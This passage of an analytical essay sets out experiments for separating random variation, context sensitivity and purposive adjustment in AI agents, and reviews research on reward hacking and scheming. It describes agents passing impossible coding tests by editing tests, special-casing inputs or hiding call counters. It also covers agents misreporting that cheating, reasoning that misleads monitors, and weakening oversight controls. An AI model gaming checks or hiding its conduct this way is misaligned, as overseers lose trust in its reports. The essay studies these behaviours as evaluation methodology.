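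Two of the tests obstructed the agent. In one, the program replaced 20% of the agent's actions with random ones and added irrelevant passages from Wikipedia to 20% of its updates. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high. In the other, a tower of up to 15 blocks collapsed when it reached a certain height, and the agent could rebuild it or give up. Models that scored higher on the main tasks generally rebuilt more, except for the Gemini models.

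Rebuilding a tower shows persistence but not necessarily improvisation. An agent that stacks the same blocks in the same way has not changed its means, and the iron filings are persistent too. Everitt and colleagues recognise a similar problem with another of their measures, the number of times a model measures a block, which doesn't distinguish deliberate effort from a model stuck repeating an output. Their score can therefore show that an agent left some of its ability unused, but a high score doesn't establish that the agent would find another method if its usual one failed.

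The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish promptly, and either could make it measure less carefully. Several outcomes may likewise influence the payment agent at once, only some of which are in its instructions. A higher score is also not always better. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles depend on partial goal-directedness, since most people want an agent to make money but not by fraud. The company wants the payment agent to try hard to pay suppliers, but to stop when it has no confirmation.

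### When chance decides whether an agent improvises

Purposive adjustment and random variation can occur in the same run. Suppose that, after the error message from the matching service, the payment agent opens the order record in 50% of runs, tries the service again in 30%, and reports the problem to a person in 20%. When the service is working, the agent opens the record in only 5% of runs. The outage explains the rise from 5% to 50%, while a random draw explains why the agent improvises by opening the record in some runs with an outage but not others.

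Lowering the temperature won't necessarily make the agent more cautious. If the choice depends on a single token and the probabilities above apply at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature squares the ratios between them.

| Response to the outage | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the order record | 0.50 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Tries the service again | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Reports to a person | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0 |

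At a temperature of 0, the agent improvises during every outage because improvising is its most probable response. If reporting to a person were the most probable response, the agent would never improvise at that setting. An engineer who wants to make the agent predictable by lowering the temperature should therefore first check which response is most probable.

An improvisation also has to work. Suppose that an agent facing an obstacle tries to improvise with probability a, that each attempt preserves the outcome with probability b, and that no other response preserves it. The probability of preserving the outcome is then a × b. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.9, that is 45%. A low success rate may therefore mean that the agent seldom tries or that its attempts seldom work, and these problems have different remedies.

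Roig chose a temperature of 0.4 to reduce random variation without making agents less able to explore other paths after a failure, but has not yet tested whether it does this. On the task with the missing companies, DeepSeek succeeded between 12 and 20 times per batch in eight batches of 30 runs. If every run had the same 53% chance of success, the number of successes per batch would have a standard deviation of about 2.7. The actual figure is 2.9, so the batches varied about as much as they would by chance alone. Some of that chance comes from the tasks, because Roig's benchmark randomises names and data between runs.

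### Reading intentions into behaviour

In the 1970s, several researchers believed that apes had learned human language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and her trainers took this as a meaningful new combination. Herb Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realising it. Nim's longest utterance was 16 signs, mostly repeated requests for an orange.

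Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, see the same mistakes in research on whether AI systems scheme, or covertly pursue goals their developers don't share. They criticise this research for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and attributing beliefs and desires to models when the results don't support it. They do not claim that scheming is impossible.

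Summerfield and colleagues' point about control conditions also applies to variable behaviour. A model may fall short of perfect behaviour because of something peculiar in its input or randomness in its output, so a lapse isn't evidence of an intention. In the chess experiment, unexpected moves counted as hacks because the agent might be trying to confuse its opponent. Summerfield and colleagues reply that it might simply have played a bad move. They also suggest replacing alarming stories with dull ones. If a model has instructions to recommend one dessert and information that another is better, it may waver between them, and nobody would find that sinister. Much of the evidence about models that resist being shut down has the same structure, with two instructions in conflict.

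Similar language appears in studies of ordinary failures. Roig describes Llama as "frustrated" when it wrote the hypothetical customer figures. The trajectory shows several failed attempts followed by an invented answer, which would look the same without frustration. Roig considers a plainer explanation for why Granite sometimes tried to run a nonexistent file called "analyze.py", which is that running a file with such a name is perhaps a likely continuation of the text. Roig's explanation of the substituted companies, that developers have trained models to be helpful, is also plausible but untested. Clearer instructions improved the agent's behavior, which fits this explanation but would also fit an agent that had no rule for missing companies and produced a likely-looking query.

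Purposive adjustment doesn't depend on settling such questions. One can claim that an outage makes the payment agent more likely to open the order record, and that suppliers get paid as a result, without attributing a wish or a belief to the agent. Both are claims about frequencies, and either could be false. Kenton and colleagues likewise offer their causal test as a way to detect goal-directed influence from what a system would do if its actions had different effects. Summerfield and colleagues themselves allow that it may be reasonable to attribute states such as goals to a system because of how it functions. Their objection to mentalistic language is a good reason to avoid writing that the payment agent "wanted" to help the supplier, but it doesn't undermine the behavioural claims.

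Their other criticisms still apply to that claim. One trajectory in which an agent gets round an obstacle is an anecdote, however ingenious the solution. Results from an artificial scenario may also not carry over to other settings. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster on stage doesn't predict how he will behave at home. An agent that keeps payments going under one set of instructions might stop at the first error under another.

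The behavioural definition also has a weakness, which stems from the vagueness that Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted. After almost any series of actions, an analyst can think of an outcome they preserved. The analyst can say that the payment agent was keeping the supplier paid if it pays, or protecting the company's money if it stops. Powers's procedure guards against this because the observer has to name the variable and predict how far it would move before applying the disturbance.

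## Experiments that tell the three sources apart

To tell the sources of variation apart, a tester has to set out beforehand what each would produce. For the payment agent, this takes three stages:

1. Repeat runs from one saved state.
2. Change the wording of the email while keeping its facts fixed.
3. Add or remove an obstacle, or change which action achieves the goal, while keeping the wording as close as possible.

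The first stage supplies the baseline for the other two.

### Repeating runs from one saved state

A saved state includes the model version, the settings, the full context and a copy of everything the tools can read or change. The tester restores this state before each run and replaces the payment tool with a dummy. Recorded tool results can stand in for live services until the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording. After that, the tester needs a simulated service that always gives the same result for the same request.

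Any remaining differences between these runs are random variation. If the engineers have also fixed the seed and made the arithmetic deterministic, the runs should be identical, and any difference suggests that the saved state is incomplete.

The saved state can come from any point in a run. Two runs that began alike may be in quite different situations by step 40, so to find out how the agent responds to an error message, the tester should save the state just after the message arrives and start every run there. The results show how likely each response is in that situation, but not how often the agent gets into it.

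Rare behaviour takes many runs to find. If a behaviour occurs with probability p, it takes about 3/p independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The exact number is 14 for a behaviour that occurs in 20% of runs, 59 for 5%, and 299 for 1%. By the same rule, after 30 runs without an unconfirmed payment, the true rate could still be almost 10%.

Published tests often use far fewer runs. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) records which of eight models tried to exploit the scoring on each of 20 tasks. Each model ran three times on each task, and a dash means that no attempt appeared. If a model takes a shortcut in 20% of runs, there is a 0.8³ = 51% chance that it takes none in three runs, so a dash is weak evidence of good behaviour.

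Comparing two rates can be cheap or expensive. By the usual approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level takes

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs in each condition. If an outage raises the share of runs in which the payment agent opens the order record from 5% to 50%, about 12 runs per condition are enough. If a new email layout raises the share of wrong payments from 1% to 3%, the tester needs about 765.

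### Changing the wording, then the obstacle

For the second stage, the tester writes several versions of the email, since a single paraphrase may happen to be harmless. Every version has the same supplier, amount and order numbers, and the tester runs each one many times. Success rates will differ between versions by chance alone. With a true rate of 85% and ten runs per version, the standard deviation of an observed rate is about 11 percentage points, so eight successes on one version and ten on another could easily be due to chance.

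In the third stage, the tester makes the matching service fail. The agent learns of the failure through text, so the failure also changes its context. To keep the context similar in a control run, the tester can report, in a message of the same length and format, that the service was slow but has confirmed the order. If the agent opens the order record after both messages, it may be responding to anything that looks like an error.

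If the agent opens the record only after a real failure, it may still be following a fixed rule. The tester can check by changing which action works. For example, in half of the outage runs, the tester can add a line to the tool descriptions saying that order records are now in an archive. An agent with a fixed rule opens the old location, while one that chooses based on what works opens the archive. The tester can also remove the goal by adding a notice that the supplier has withdrawn the invoice. If the agent was matching the invoice in order to pay it, it should stop.

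| Comparison | Random variation | Context sensitivity | Purposive adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same saved state | Behaviour varies at a steady rate | Adds no variation | Varies only if chance decides whether or how the agent improvises |
| New wording, same facts | Rates stay the same | Rates change | Rates stay about the same |
| Obstacle added | Rates stay the same | Behaviour may change, but with no tendency to preserve the outcome | Means change and the outcome tends to survive |
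| Different action now works | Rates stay the same | Behaviour may change, but doesn't follow the working action | The agent switches to the working action |

An agent can show several of these patterns at once. It might improvise during outages, but only in half of them, and more often when the error message is in capital letters.

*SchemeArena* (2026) uses a similar design to study scheming, switching factors such as goals, hints and oversight on and off separately for five agents. Adding a long-term goal had the largest effect and sharply raised scheming in every model. But agents also schemed to some extent with every factor switched off, and without that baseline the experimenters would have overestimated the goal's effect.

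### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance puts numbers on the first two stages. Let Y be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let c be the context, here the email layout. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|c)] + Var(E[Y|c]).

The first term on the right is the average variance among runs with the same layout. The second is the variance of the success rates across layouts. If the rest of the state is fixed, the first term measures random variation and the second measures sensitivity to the layout.

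Suppose four layouts are equally common, and the agent succeeds with probability 0.95 on three of them and 0.55 on the fourth. Its overall success rate is 0.85. A variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has variance p(1 − p), so:

- total variance = 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275
- within layouts = (3 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 4 = 0.0975
- between layouts = (3 × 0.10² + 0.30²) / 4 = 0.03.

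The intraclass correlation is the between-group share of the total variance, here 0.03 / 0.1275, or about 0.24. Roughly three-quarters of the variance is random, yet one layout causes three-quarters of all failures. In four runs, one per layout, 0.60 failures are expected, and that layout contributes 0.45 of them. An engineer who saw only the correlation might conclude that layouts hardly matter.

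Doubling a variance gives the probability that two runs have different results. This is 2 × 0.0975 = 19.5% for runs with the same layout and 25.5% for runs with independently chosen layouts.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, applied the intraclass correlation to agents, with questions in place of layouts. A high value means some questions are reliably easy for the agent and others reliably hard. The researchers ran most of their agents 64 times on each question from GAIA, which tests web searches and file handling, and on each of 50 sampled questions from FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents. The correlation ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA and from about 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES.

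Mustahsan and colleagues treat the correlation as a sign of how consistent an agent is, and recommend trusting a gain in accuracy only if the correlation rises too. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-5 scored 44.2% with a correlation of 0.629, compared with GPT-4o's 6.6% and 0.304. They take this as a gain in both ability and consistency, but their figures imply that GPT-4o was more consistent, mainly because it nearly always failed. The implied within-question variance is about 0.044 for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5, so two runs of the same question had different outcomes about 9% of the time for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-5. GPT-5's correlation was higher because its success rates differed much more from question to question.

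The number of runs also affects the estimate. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, the correlation fell from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.304 with 64. Even if every question had the same true success rate, the observed rates would differ by chance. With T runs per question, this adds the within-question variance divided by T to the apparent between-question variance. The published formula doesn't subtract this amount, and that omission would account for most of the fall. Mustahsan and colleagues report that the estimate settles after 8 to 16 runs on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest. In the layout example, with ten runs per layout, chance variation would raise the between-layout term from 0.03 to about 0.04 unless the tester corrects for it.

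They advise spending the budget on as many questions as possible, with few runs of each. That is right for estimating average accuracy, but a tester who wants to separate the sources needs to run each context repeatedly, because one run per layout can't distinguish random variation from the effect of the layout.

The within-question term in this study also includes more than random variation. Many of the agents searched the live web, and runs that took over 120 seconds counted as failures. A changed search result or a slow server would therefore look like inconsistency in the agent.

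### Why the split can't identify purpose

Purposive adjustment can appear in either term. Suppose the matching service is down in half of all runs, and the agent opens the order record in 50% of runs during an outage and 5% otherwise. Y is now 1 if the agent opens the record and 0 if it doesn't. The total variance is 0.199, of which 0.149 is within the two conditions and 0.051 is between them. The intraclass correlation is about 0.25, almost the same as in the layout example, even though the agent is improvising here and the layout example involved a reading error.

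The experimenter's choices also determine which variance term, if any, the improvisation contributes to. If every run starts with the service down, opening the record contributes only to the within term. If only some runs start with an outage, and the agent always opens the record in those runs and never in the others, the behaviour contributes only to the between term. If Y records whether the supplier gets paid, and every route the agent takes succeeds, both terms are zero because the agent's adjustments keep the outcome the same in every run.

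The tester therefore has to look at the direction of a change as well as its size. Evidence of purpose comes from the third stage, where a purposive agent should use whichever action works and still reach the named outcome despite the obstacle.

### Bias and variance in *The Hot Mess of AI*

A related method divides an AI system's errors instead of all its variation. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. They use the decomposition

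error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the system's average answer lies from the correct one, and variance measures how far individual answers lie from that average. Error incoherence is total variance divided by total error over a set of questions. A value of 0 means the system makes the same error every time, and values near 1 mean its errors vary from sample to sample. Unlike the intraclass correlation, which measures differences between groups, error incoherence requires a correct answer.

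For a programming task, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed and measured error as the squared difference from a perfect result. If an attempt passes a test with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so error incoherence is p. Incoherence is therefore 0 for a test that the agent fails every time and 0.9 for one that it fails in a tenth of attempts.

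The researchers generally took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. In all these areas, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models' errors were more consistent in kind than smaller models' errors on easy questions, but not on hard ones.

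Hard questions tend to require longer reasoning, which could explain the main result. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median length. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error incoherence was substantially higher in the longer attempts. This makes difficulty an unlikely explanation but doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A model may reason longer in the runs where an early token started it on an unpromising approach, and a long argument can end in more different answers than a short one. Raising the models' reasoning budget, which comes closer to an experiment on length, slightly reduced error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

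On the science and general-knowledge questions, every sample also came with a different random set of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance there combines sampling with sensitivity to context. The four email layouts show how much combining the two can matter. Error incoherence is 0.39 / 0.60 = 0.65 when calculated separately for each layout, but it rises to 0.85 if the tester mixes the layouts and treats them as one question, because the consistent part of the fourth layout's failures then counts as variance. The programming result doesn't have this problem, since those samples differed only in their random seeds.

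### Whether variable outcomes show a lack of purpose

The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper defines "incoherence" as the share of error due to variance, which is not the word's normal meaning. By this definition, a system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely incoherent, but the post argues that this is no reason to conclude that the system could not pursue a harmful goal. Under the same definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer would be perfectly coherent. The post accepts that the paper could have reported a result about task length, but argues that its claims about model size are selective and its conclusions about future systems are unjustified.

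One of the researchers agreed in the comments that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, apologised for a hastily written blog post about the paper and said the team had revised it. In the revised post, the team calls the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence inconsistent and describes the results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures. Sohl-Dickstein still defends the paper, arguing that measured trends predict the behaviour of advanced systems better than thought experiments, and that a system that deceives its developers would show up as bias because it would consistently achieve an outcome they didn't want.

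This last argument works only if the tester measures the right outcome. Suppose the matching service fails at random in a fifth of runs, and the payment agent always pays. If the tester scores whether confirmation came before payment, the agent succeeds in 80% of runs. The error is 0.20, the squared bias 0.04 and the variance 0.16, so error incoherence is 0.8. If the tester instead scores whether the supplier gets paid, the same runs have no variance. The agent looks inconsistent on the first score because it did nothing to ensure that confirmation came before payment.

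Holding the service's state fixed would remove this effect, but an agent pursuing a goal can also vary its behavior within one state. A good player of rock-paper-scissors varies moves at random because a predictable player loses. Similarly, the payment agent could choose at random between two ways of checking an order, one less reliable than the other. Its results would vary even though both were ways of getting the invoice paid. How much an agent's outcomes vary therefore doesn't show whether it has a purpose. The broken model, for example, produces constant outcomes without having one. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined target and that this limits what they can measure about hidden or open-ended goals.

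*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that a long run may go wrong because information from early in the context has lost its influence, because the agent never looked for information it needed, or because training gave it the wrong priorities. All three can add to variance, but they need different remedies. The post proposes repeating the important information just before the decision, and separately giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more. It predicts that these changes would fix most failures, but nobody has reported trying them on the hot mess paper's data. A proper test would need a control in which the tester repeats an irrelevant passage of the same length, since any late addition changes the context.

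### Coding tasks that an agent can't pass honestly

In the payment example, the instructions require confirmation and the obstacle makes it unavailable. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a large set of programming tasks with the same kind of conflict, by altering the automatic tests of existing tasks to contradict the written specification. In one version, they changed a single expected value, so a function that should return 2 has to return 3 to pass. In another, they added a test that contradicts an existing one. An agent can then pass every test only by violating the specification, and Zhong and colleagues call its pass rate the cheating rate. The term describes the result and requires no claim about the agent's intentions.

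GPT-5 passed 76% of the single-value tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve large software projects, but only 2.9% of those based on LiveCodeBench, which involve smaller programming problems. It passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests. Agents edited the tests, wrote special code for the tested input, redefined what "equal" means, or counted calls so that a function could give different answers to the same input. One would expect this range of methods from agents preserving a passed test, although many models relied mainly on one method. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in over 79% of their cheating runs on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks.

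Comparing altered tasks with originals is a third-stage test, because the texts can differ by as little as one number. *Hodoscope* (2026), a study of automatic monitoring, compared about 7,000 of GPT-5's actions on original tasks with about 26,000 on impossible ones. Groups of actions that changed tests, added special cases or kept hidden counts appeared only on the impossible tasks, which is good evidence that the obstacle led GPT-5 to take them.

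The instructions also mattered. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate ranged from 92% to 1% depending on the prompt. The loosest instruction was to follow the specification and pass all tests. The strictest was to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to tailor the code to the tests. The choice of prompt made no significant difference to performance on the original tasks, so it mattered mainly when the tests were contradictory. On SWE-bench the effect was smaller, and the rate was 66% under a looser prompt and 54% under the strict one. Ambiguous instructions can't fully explain the cheating there, since the agent cheated in more than half of its runs even under the strict prompt.

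Zhong and colleagues also let agents flag a task for a person and stop. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. So passing the tests was not an outcome that the OpenAI models, at least, preserved regardless of the alternatives. Part of the fall may have occurred simply because flagging ended the run, leaving fewer attempts in which to cheat. Repeated failure did increase cheating somewhat, as allowing several submissions raised the average rate from 33% to 38%.

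Making the tests read-only reduced cheating by Opus 4.1 in particular, which had mostly cheated by editing tests. An agent whose purpose is to pass the tests would look for another method once it learned that its edits had no effect. But Opus 4.1 may not have learned this, because the experimenters restored altered tests only when they scored the result. The reduction therefore doesn't show whether it would have looked for another method.

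Pass rates in 2026 still differ widely between models. *ALEval*, an experiment on whether models lie about cheating, tested six models on 103 impossible LiveCodeBench tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 92.2% of them, GPT-5.4 80.6% and GLM-5.1 75.7%, compared with 4.9% for Grok 4.20, 3.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.9% for Qwen 3.6 Plus.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested newer models on their own set of 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. In the prompt, they told agents to implement the specification and not to modify the test file, and said the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 120 runs each. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%.

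They then added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority if a test contradicts it. After that, no agent cheated in any of the 280 runs across seven models, although the true rate could still be as high as about 1% overall, or about 7% for a single model with 40 runs. The sentence changed more than the prompt's wording, because the original had left open whether the agent's task was to meet the specification or to get the work accepted. Most agents that cheated under the original prompt were probably treating acceptance as the goal, and they stopped when the instructions ruled that out. The effects of added pressure and of a warning about a human auditor were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

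Trends over time are harder to interpret. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that violations on another programming test, SWE-bench Pro, rose from 2% of tasks for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then dropped sharply with the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The study counts a task as a violation if any attempt at it contained one. An agent that cheats in 10% of attempts would have violations on 10% of tasks with one attempt per task and 41% with five. The test configurations also differed in what agents could reach over the network, so the models' tendencies may account for only part of the trend.

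Researchers also dispute whether reported cases of models resisting shutdown reflected a goal or ambiguous instructions. Such questions are harder to answer outside the laboratory, where nobody can rerun the case without the obstacle. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of publicly reported incidents, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files without being asked. The agent might be pursuing a different objective, or it might have misunderstood or lost track of its instructions. The researchers instructed their classifier to treat unclear cases as ordinary errors. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it means their count isn't a neutral estimate of how often agents act on other goals.

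### Stated reasoning as evidence

Many models write out reasoning before they act. This can show that an agent had written down a fact before acting, but it doesn't establish the purpose of the action. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the three models that cheated identified the conflict between test and specification in their reasoning 95% of the time. This is evidence that they hadn't simply overlooked it. But it doesn't show that recognising the conflict led them to cheat, since an agent that behaves well may notice the conflict just as often.

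Final reports were much less informative, with the same three models clearly disclosing the conflict only 27% of the time. A company that reads only the payment agent's file note could easily miss that the agent knew the service was down.

A model's account of what it would do is even weaker evidence. Before the coding tasks, Ozer and Nti gave seven models written dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut. Answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose it, even when told to assume human impulses, yet it had the highest cheating rate of the five models in the main coding experiment.

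An agent's written reasoning can also fail to match its actions. In *SchemeArena*, pressure often led agents to write reasoning about scheming without acting on it, while other agents schemed without writing any such reasoning. A monitor that relied only on the reasoning would raise false alarms in the first case and miss the scheming in the second.

Asking the agent afterwards doesn't settle its purpose either. *ALEval* asked each model that had passed an impossible task whether it had "reward hacked", meaning that it had gained a score without doing the intended work. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered yes every time, which *ALEval* interprets as a sign of confusion about the task rather than bad intent. But an agent that knowingly took the shortcut and had no reason to hide it would be just as likely to answer yes. Grok 4.20 denied it in 3 of 5 cases, but five cases are too few to support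 much of a conclusion. A model may also regard changing a broken test as a repair, so "Have you changed the tests?" would be a clearer question, as *ALEval* suggests.

An agent's stated reasoning is most useful as a source of predictions. If the payment agent writes that it is opening the order record because the matching service is down, the tester can repeatedly restart the agent from the same state with the service working. If the agent still opens the record about as often, the outage was not the reason.

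## Which sources count as approximate adjustment

FRAM's account of how variability combines depends on approximate adjustment, so an analyst applying it to an agent needs to know how much of the agent's variability is approximate adjustment. The table below applies the four conditions for approximate adjustment to each source of variability. Context sensitivity has two rows because a change in context may or may not matter to the task.

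| Source | Work departs from the plan | Agent registers the departure | Agent changes its means to keep an outcome | Fit is rough because resources are limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | No | No | No | No |
| Sensitivity to irrelevant form | Sometimes | Only in that the text alters its output | No | No |
| Response to a relevant fact | Yes, unless the procedure covers the fact | Yes | Only if the response preserves an outcome | Sometimes |
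| Purposive adjustment | Usually | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

When two file notes differ only because of a sampling draw, the agent is not responding to anything in the work. FRAM can still record the difference as internal variability. But on a shared server, some of the randomness depends on how many other customers are sending requests, and an analyst could reasonably call that part external, since Hollnagel lists overloading among the external influences on technology.

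A new email layout may well differ from what the company expected when it wrote the agent's instructions. The layout enters the context and changes the agent's output, so the agent registers it in a weak sense. But an agent that sends the earlier order number has not changed its means in order to keep anything. It would have adjusted if it had noticed the unfamiliar layout and looked up the order number in the company's records before going on.

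Responses to relevant facts are harder to classify. If the matching service rejects an order and the agent withholds payment as instructed, it hasn't departed from the plan. But suppose the order is in pounds and the invoice is in euros, which the instructions don't cover. An agent that mentions the euros in its file note and then pays the same number of pounds has responded to the fact without preserving the right payment. An agent that converts the amount at the day's exchange rate has preserved it at least roughly, since the contract may fix a different rate that the agent can't see. Converting the amount meets all four conditions and is also a purposive adjustment.

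### Limited resources or poor knowledge

Some purposive adjustments don't meet the last condition, because they are exact or are imprecise for reasons other than a shortage of resources. Whether an adjustment meets it depends partly on what counts as a resource. The handbook's statement of the principle lists time, materials and information, and *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM* lists time, manpower and information. But Hollnagel also includes competence when he explains the resource aspect of a function. If a lack of competence counted as a limited resource, any mistake made out of ignorance would meet the condition, and the condition would exclude almost nothing, so the narrower lists are more useful here.

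Suppose the matching service is down and the payment agent has to compare the invoice with the order on its own. It might check only the totals because it has one turn left, or it might be unable to check the price because part of the order record is missing. In both cases, its resources are limited. In a third case, the agent has plenty of turns and compares every line, but it doesn't know that the service also looks for duplicates, so it pays an invoice that the company already paid last week. It could have checked the list of past payments with one tool call, so the error came from its poor understanding of what a match involves.

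An analyst can tell these cases apart by relaxing one limit at a time. Extra turns should help in the first case and a complete record in the second, while neither would help in the third. The second and third cases are hard to distinguish because telling the agent about duplicates also gives it information. They differ in whether the agent could have found that information during the run, which an analyst can usually determine from the trajectory.

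Experiments suggest that agents' shortfalls have both causes. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (2026) compared the same models at different levels of reasoning effort. More effort helped GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 a great deal, so their lower-effort versions were probably short of a resource. But the gain varied across model families, and many versions did not seem to apply a sound strategy consistently. The plain average score across the models was 0.356, while a score that penalised instability averaged 0.151.

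In the block-tower experiment by Everitt and colleagues, models took too few measurements even though measurements weren't scarce, so their rough results don't meet the condition. Even if training had taught the models to save effort, the shortage would have been in the training, not in the situation.

### A FRAM analysis of a coding agent

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied FRAM to a coding agent that an AI company uses on its own software. They use "loss of control" to mean a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt changes made with AI in time to prevent serious harm. They reconstructed a typical company from public documents rather than studying a particular one, and also analysed it with STPA and a related method for early designs.

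Carlucci and colleagues' FRAM model has four main functions. A developer gives the agent a task and submits the result, the agent writes and runs code, automatic checks and a human reviewer determine whether the code is integrated, and a monitoring team scores the agent's sessions for risk. Two background functions supply the infrastructure and set the policies. They described how the output of each main function could vary in timing and precision, and asked what might happen if several functions were only just acceptable at the same time.

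They had to override FRAM's default assumption that technology varies little. They describe the agent's output as varying often, widely and with context, much as a person's does. But they say the agent works at machine speed and lacks the social accountability and situational awareness that restrain people. They suggest FRAM may need a formal extension for functions that are neither human nor technological in the usual sense.

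The handbook permits the override. It treats technology as stable only "unless there is reason to believe otherwise", and it accepts that software can vary because nobody fully knows how it works. But it doesn't explain how such a function varies. An analyst can use approximate adjustment to explain why people's performance varies, but changing an agent's variability from low to high doesn't provide an equivalent explanation.

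### What the joint list leaves undecided

Carlucci and colleagues list the agent's main internal sources of variability as the limits of the model's capability, random sampling, possible misalignment between its training objectives and security goals, and "helpful" tendencies that override caution. The external sources are the quality of the instructions, the quality of the sandbox settings (which restrict where the agent's code can run), and the existing code that the agent reads.

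The internal list mixes different kinds of explanation. Suppose the agent gives its program access to a whole folder when the program needs only one file. If an unlikely random draw caused this, most reruns from the same state would keep the access narrow. If the agent doesn't understand file permissions, it would make the same mistake in most runs, including those where narrow access was already working. If it tends to put finishing the task before caution, it would widen access mainly when the existing permissions blocked the task. Only this last case looks like an adjustment, but a FRAM model would record an imprecise output in all three.

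Misalignment is harder to separate, because training that rewards finished tasks could have produced the "helpful" tendency. Sampling can also combine with the other sources, for example by determining which runs show a tendency. So an analyst can't tell from the list which items compete as explanations of the same event and which could all be true of it.

Sensitivity to irrelevant wording doesn't clearly belong on either list. Two equally good instructions can lead to different code. The wording comes from outside the agent, but the agent's sensitivity to it is a property of the model. *Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking* conflates the sources more explicitly, attributing sensitivity to phrasing, model state and sampling strategy to probabilistic text generation. Phrasing also affects deterministic agents, so probabilistic generation can't be the reason agents are sensitive to it.

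Carlucci and colleagues are clearer about another limit. They write that FRAM assumes variability comes from people and systems doing their best under imperfect conditions, not from "deliberate optimisation against ...". An agent that changed its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate this assumption, though they say none of their findings requires such an agent. The assumption also fits random variation poorly, since a sampling draw isn't an attempt to do anything well. The method's usual explanation may therefore not apply to at least two of the four internal sources, sampling and possible misalignment.

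The analysis produced four patterns by which safeguards could weaken although no part had failed. How far each depends on approximate adjustment varies a good deal:

- **Drifting controls.** Over months, staff grant exceptions to permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. They are adapting to pressure for output and to too many alerts, so this is approximate adjustment in the ordinary sense, by people.
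- **A change of model.** The company installs a new model while its monitoring still suits the old one. Staff may have released the model early because they were short of time, but the change in the agent's behaviour is not itself an adjustment.
- **Saturated code.** The agent's code becomes part of what it reads for later tasks, and any consistent bias gradually enters the tests that should detect it. This requires a bias and a feedback loop, but no obstacle that the agent gets round.
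- **Anchored review.** A reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code and tends to confirm the explanation. Carlucci and colleagues stress that this happens to careful reviewers too and isn't a matter of time pressure. It is closer to context sensitivity, this time in a person.

FRAM's formal definition of functional resonance requires several approximate adjustments to coincide, and only the drifting controls clearly meet it. The other three may be just as dangerous, and finding them was useful, but FRAM's theory of human adjustment doesn't explain them.

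The patterns are also still hypotheses, since Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of them occurs. FRAM is meant for analysing work as people actually do it, but they relied only on published descriptions. A language model helped to suggest couplings and candidate patterns. They dropped two early candidates, one because it was unrealistic given the company's assumed safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

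### The argument that causes do not matter

A defender of FRAM could reply that this sorting is unnecessary. Hollnagel tells analysts to concentrate on the variability of a function's output, since variability that never reaches the output is in principle unimportant. The next function receives only the output, so a reviewer checking faulty code has the same work to do whether the fault came from a random draw, an odd phrase in the instructions or a clever workaround. The analyst often can't discover the cause anyway.

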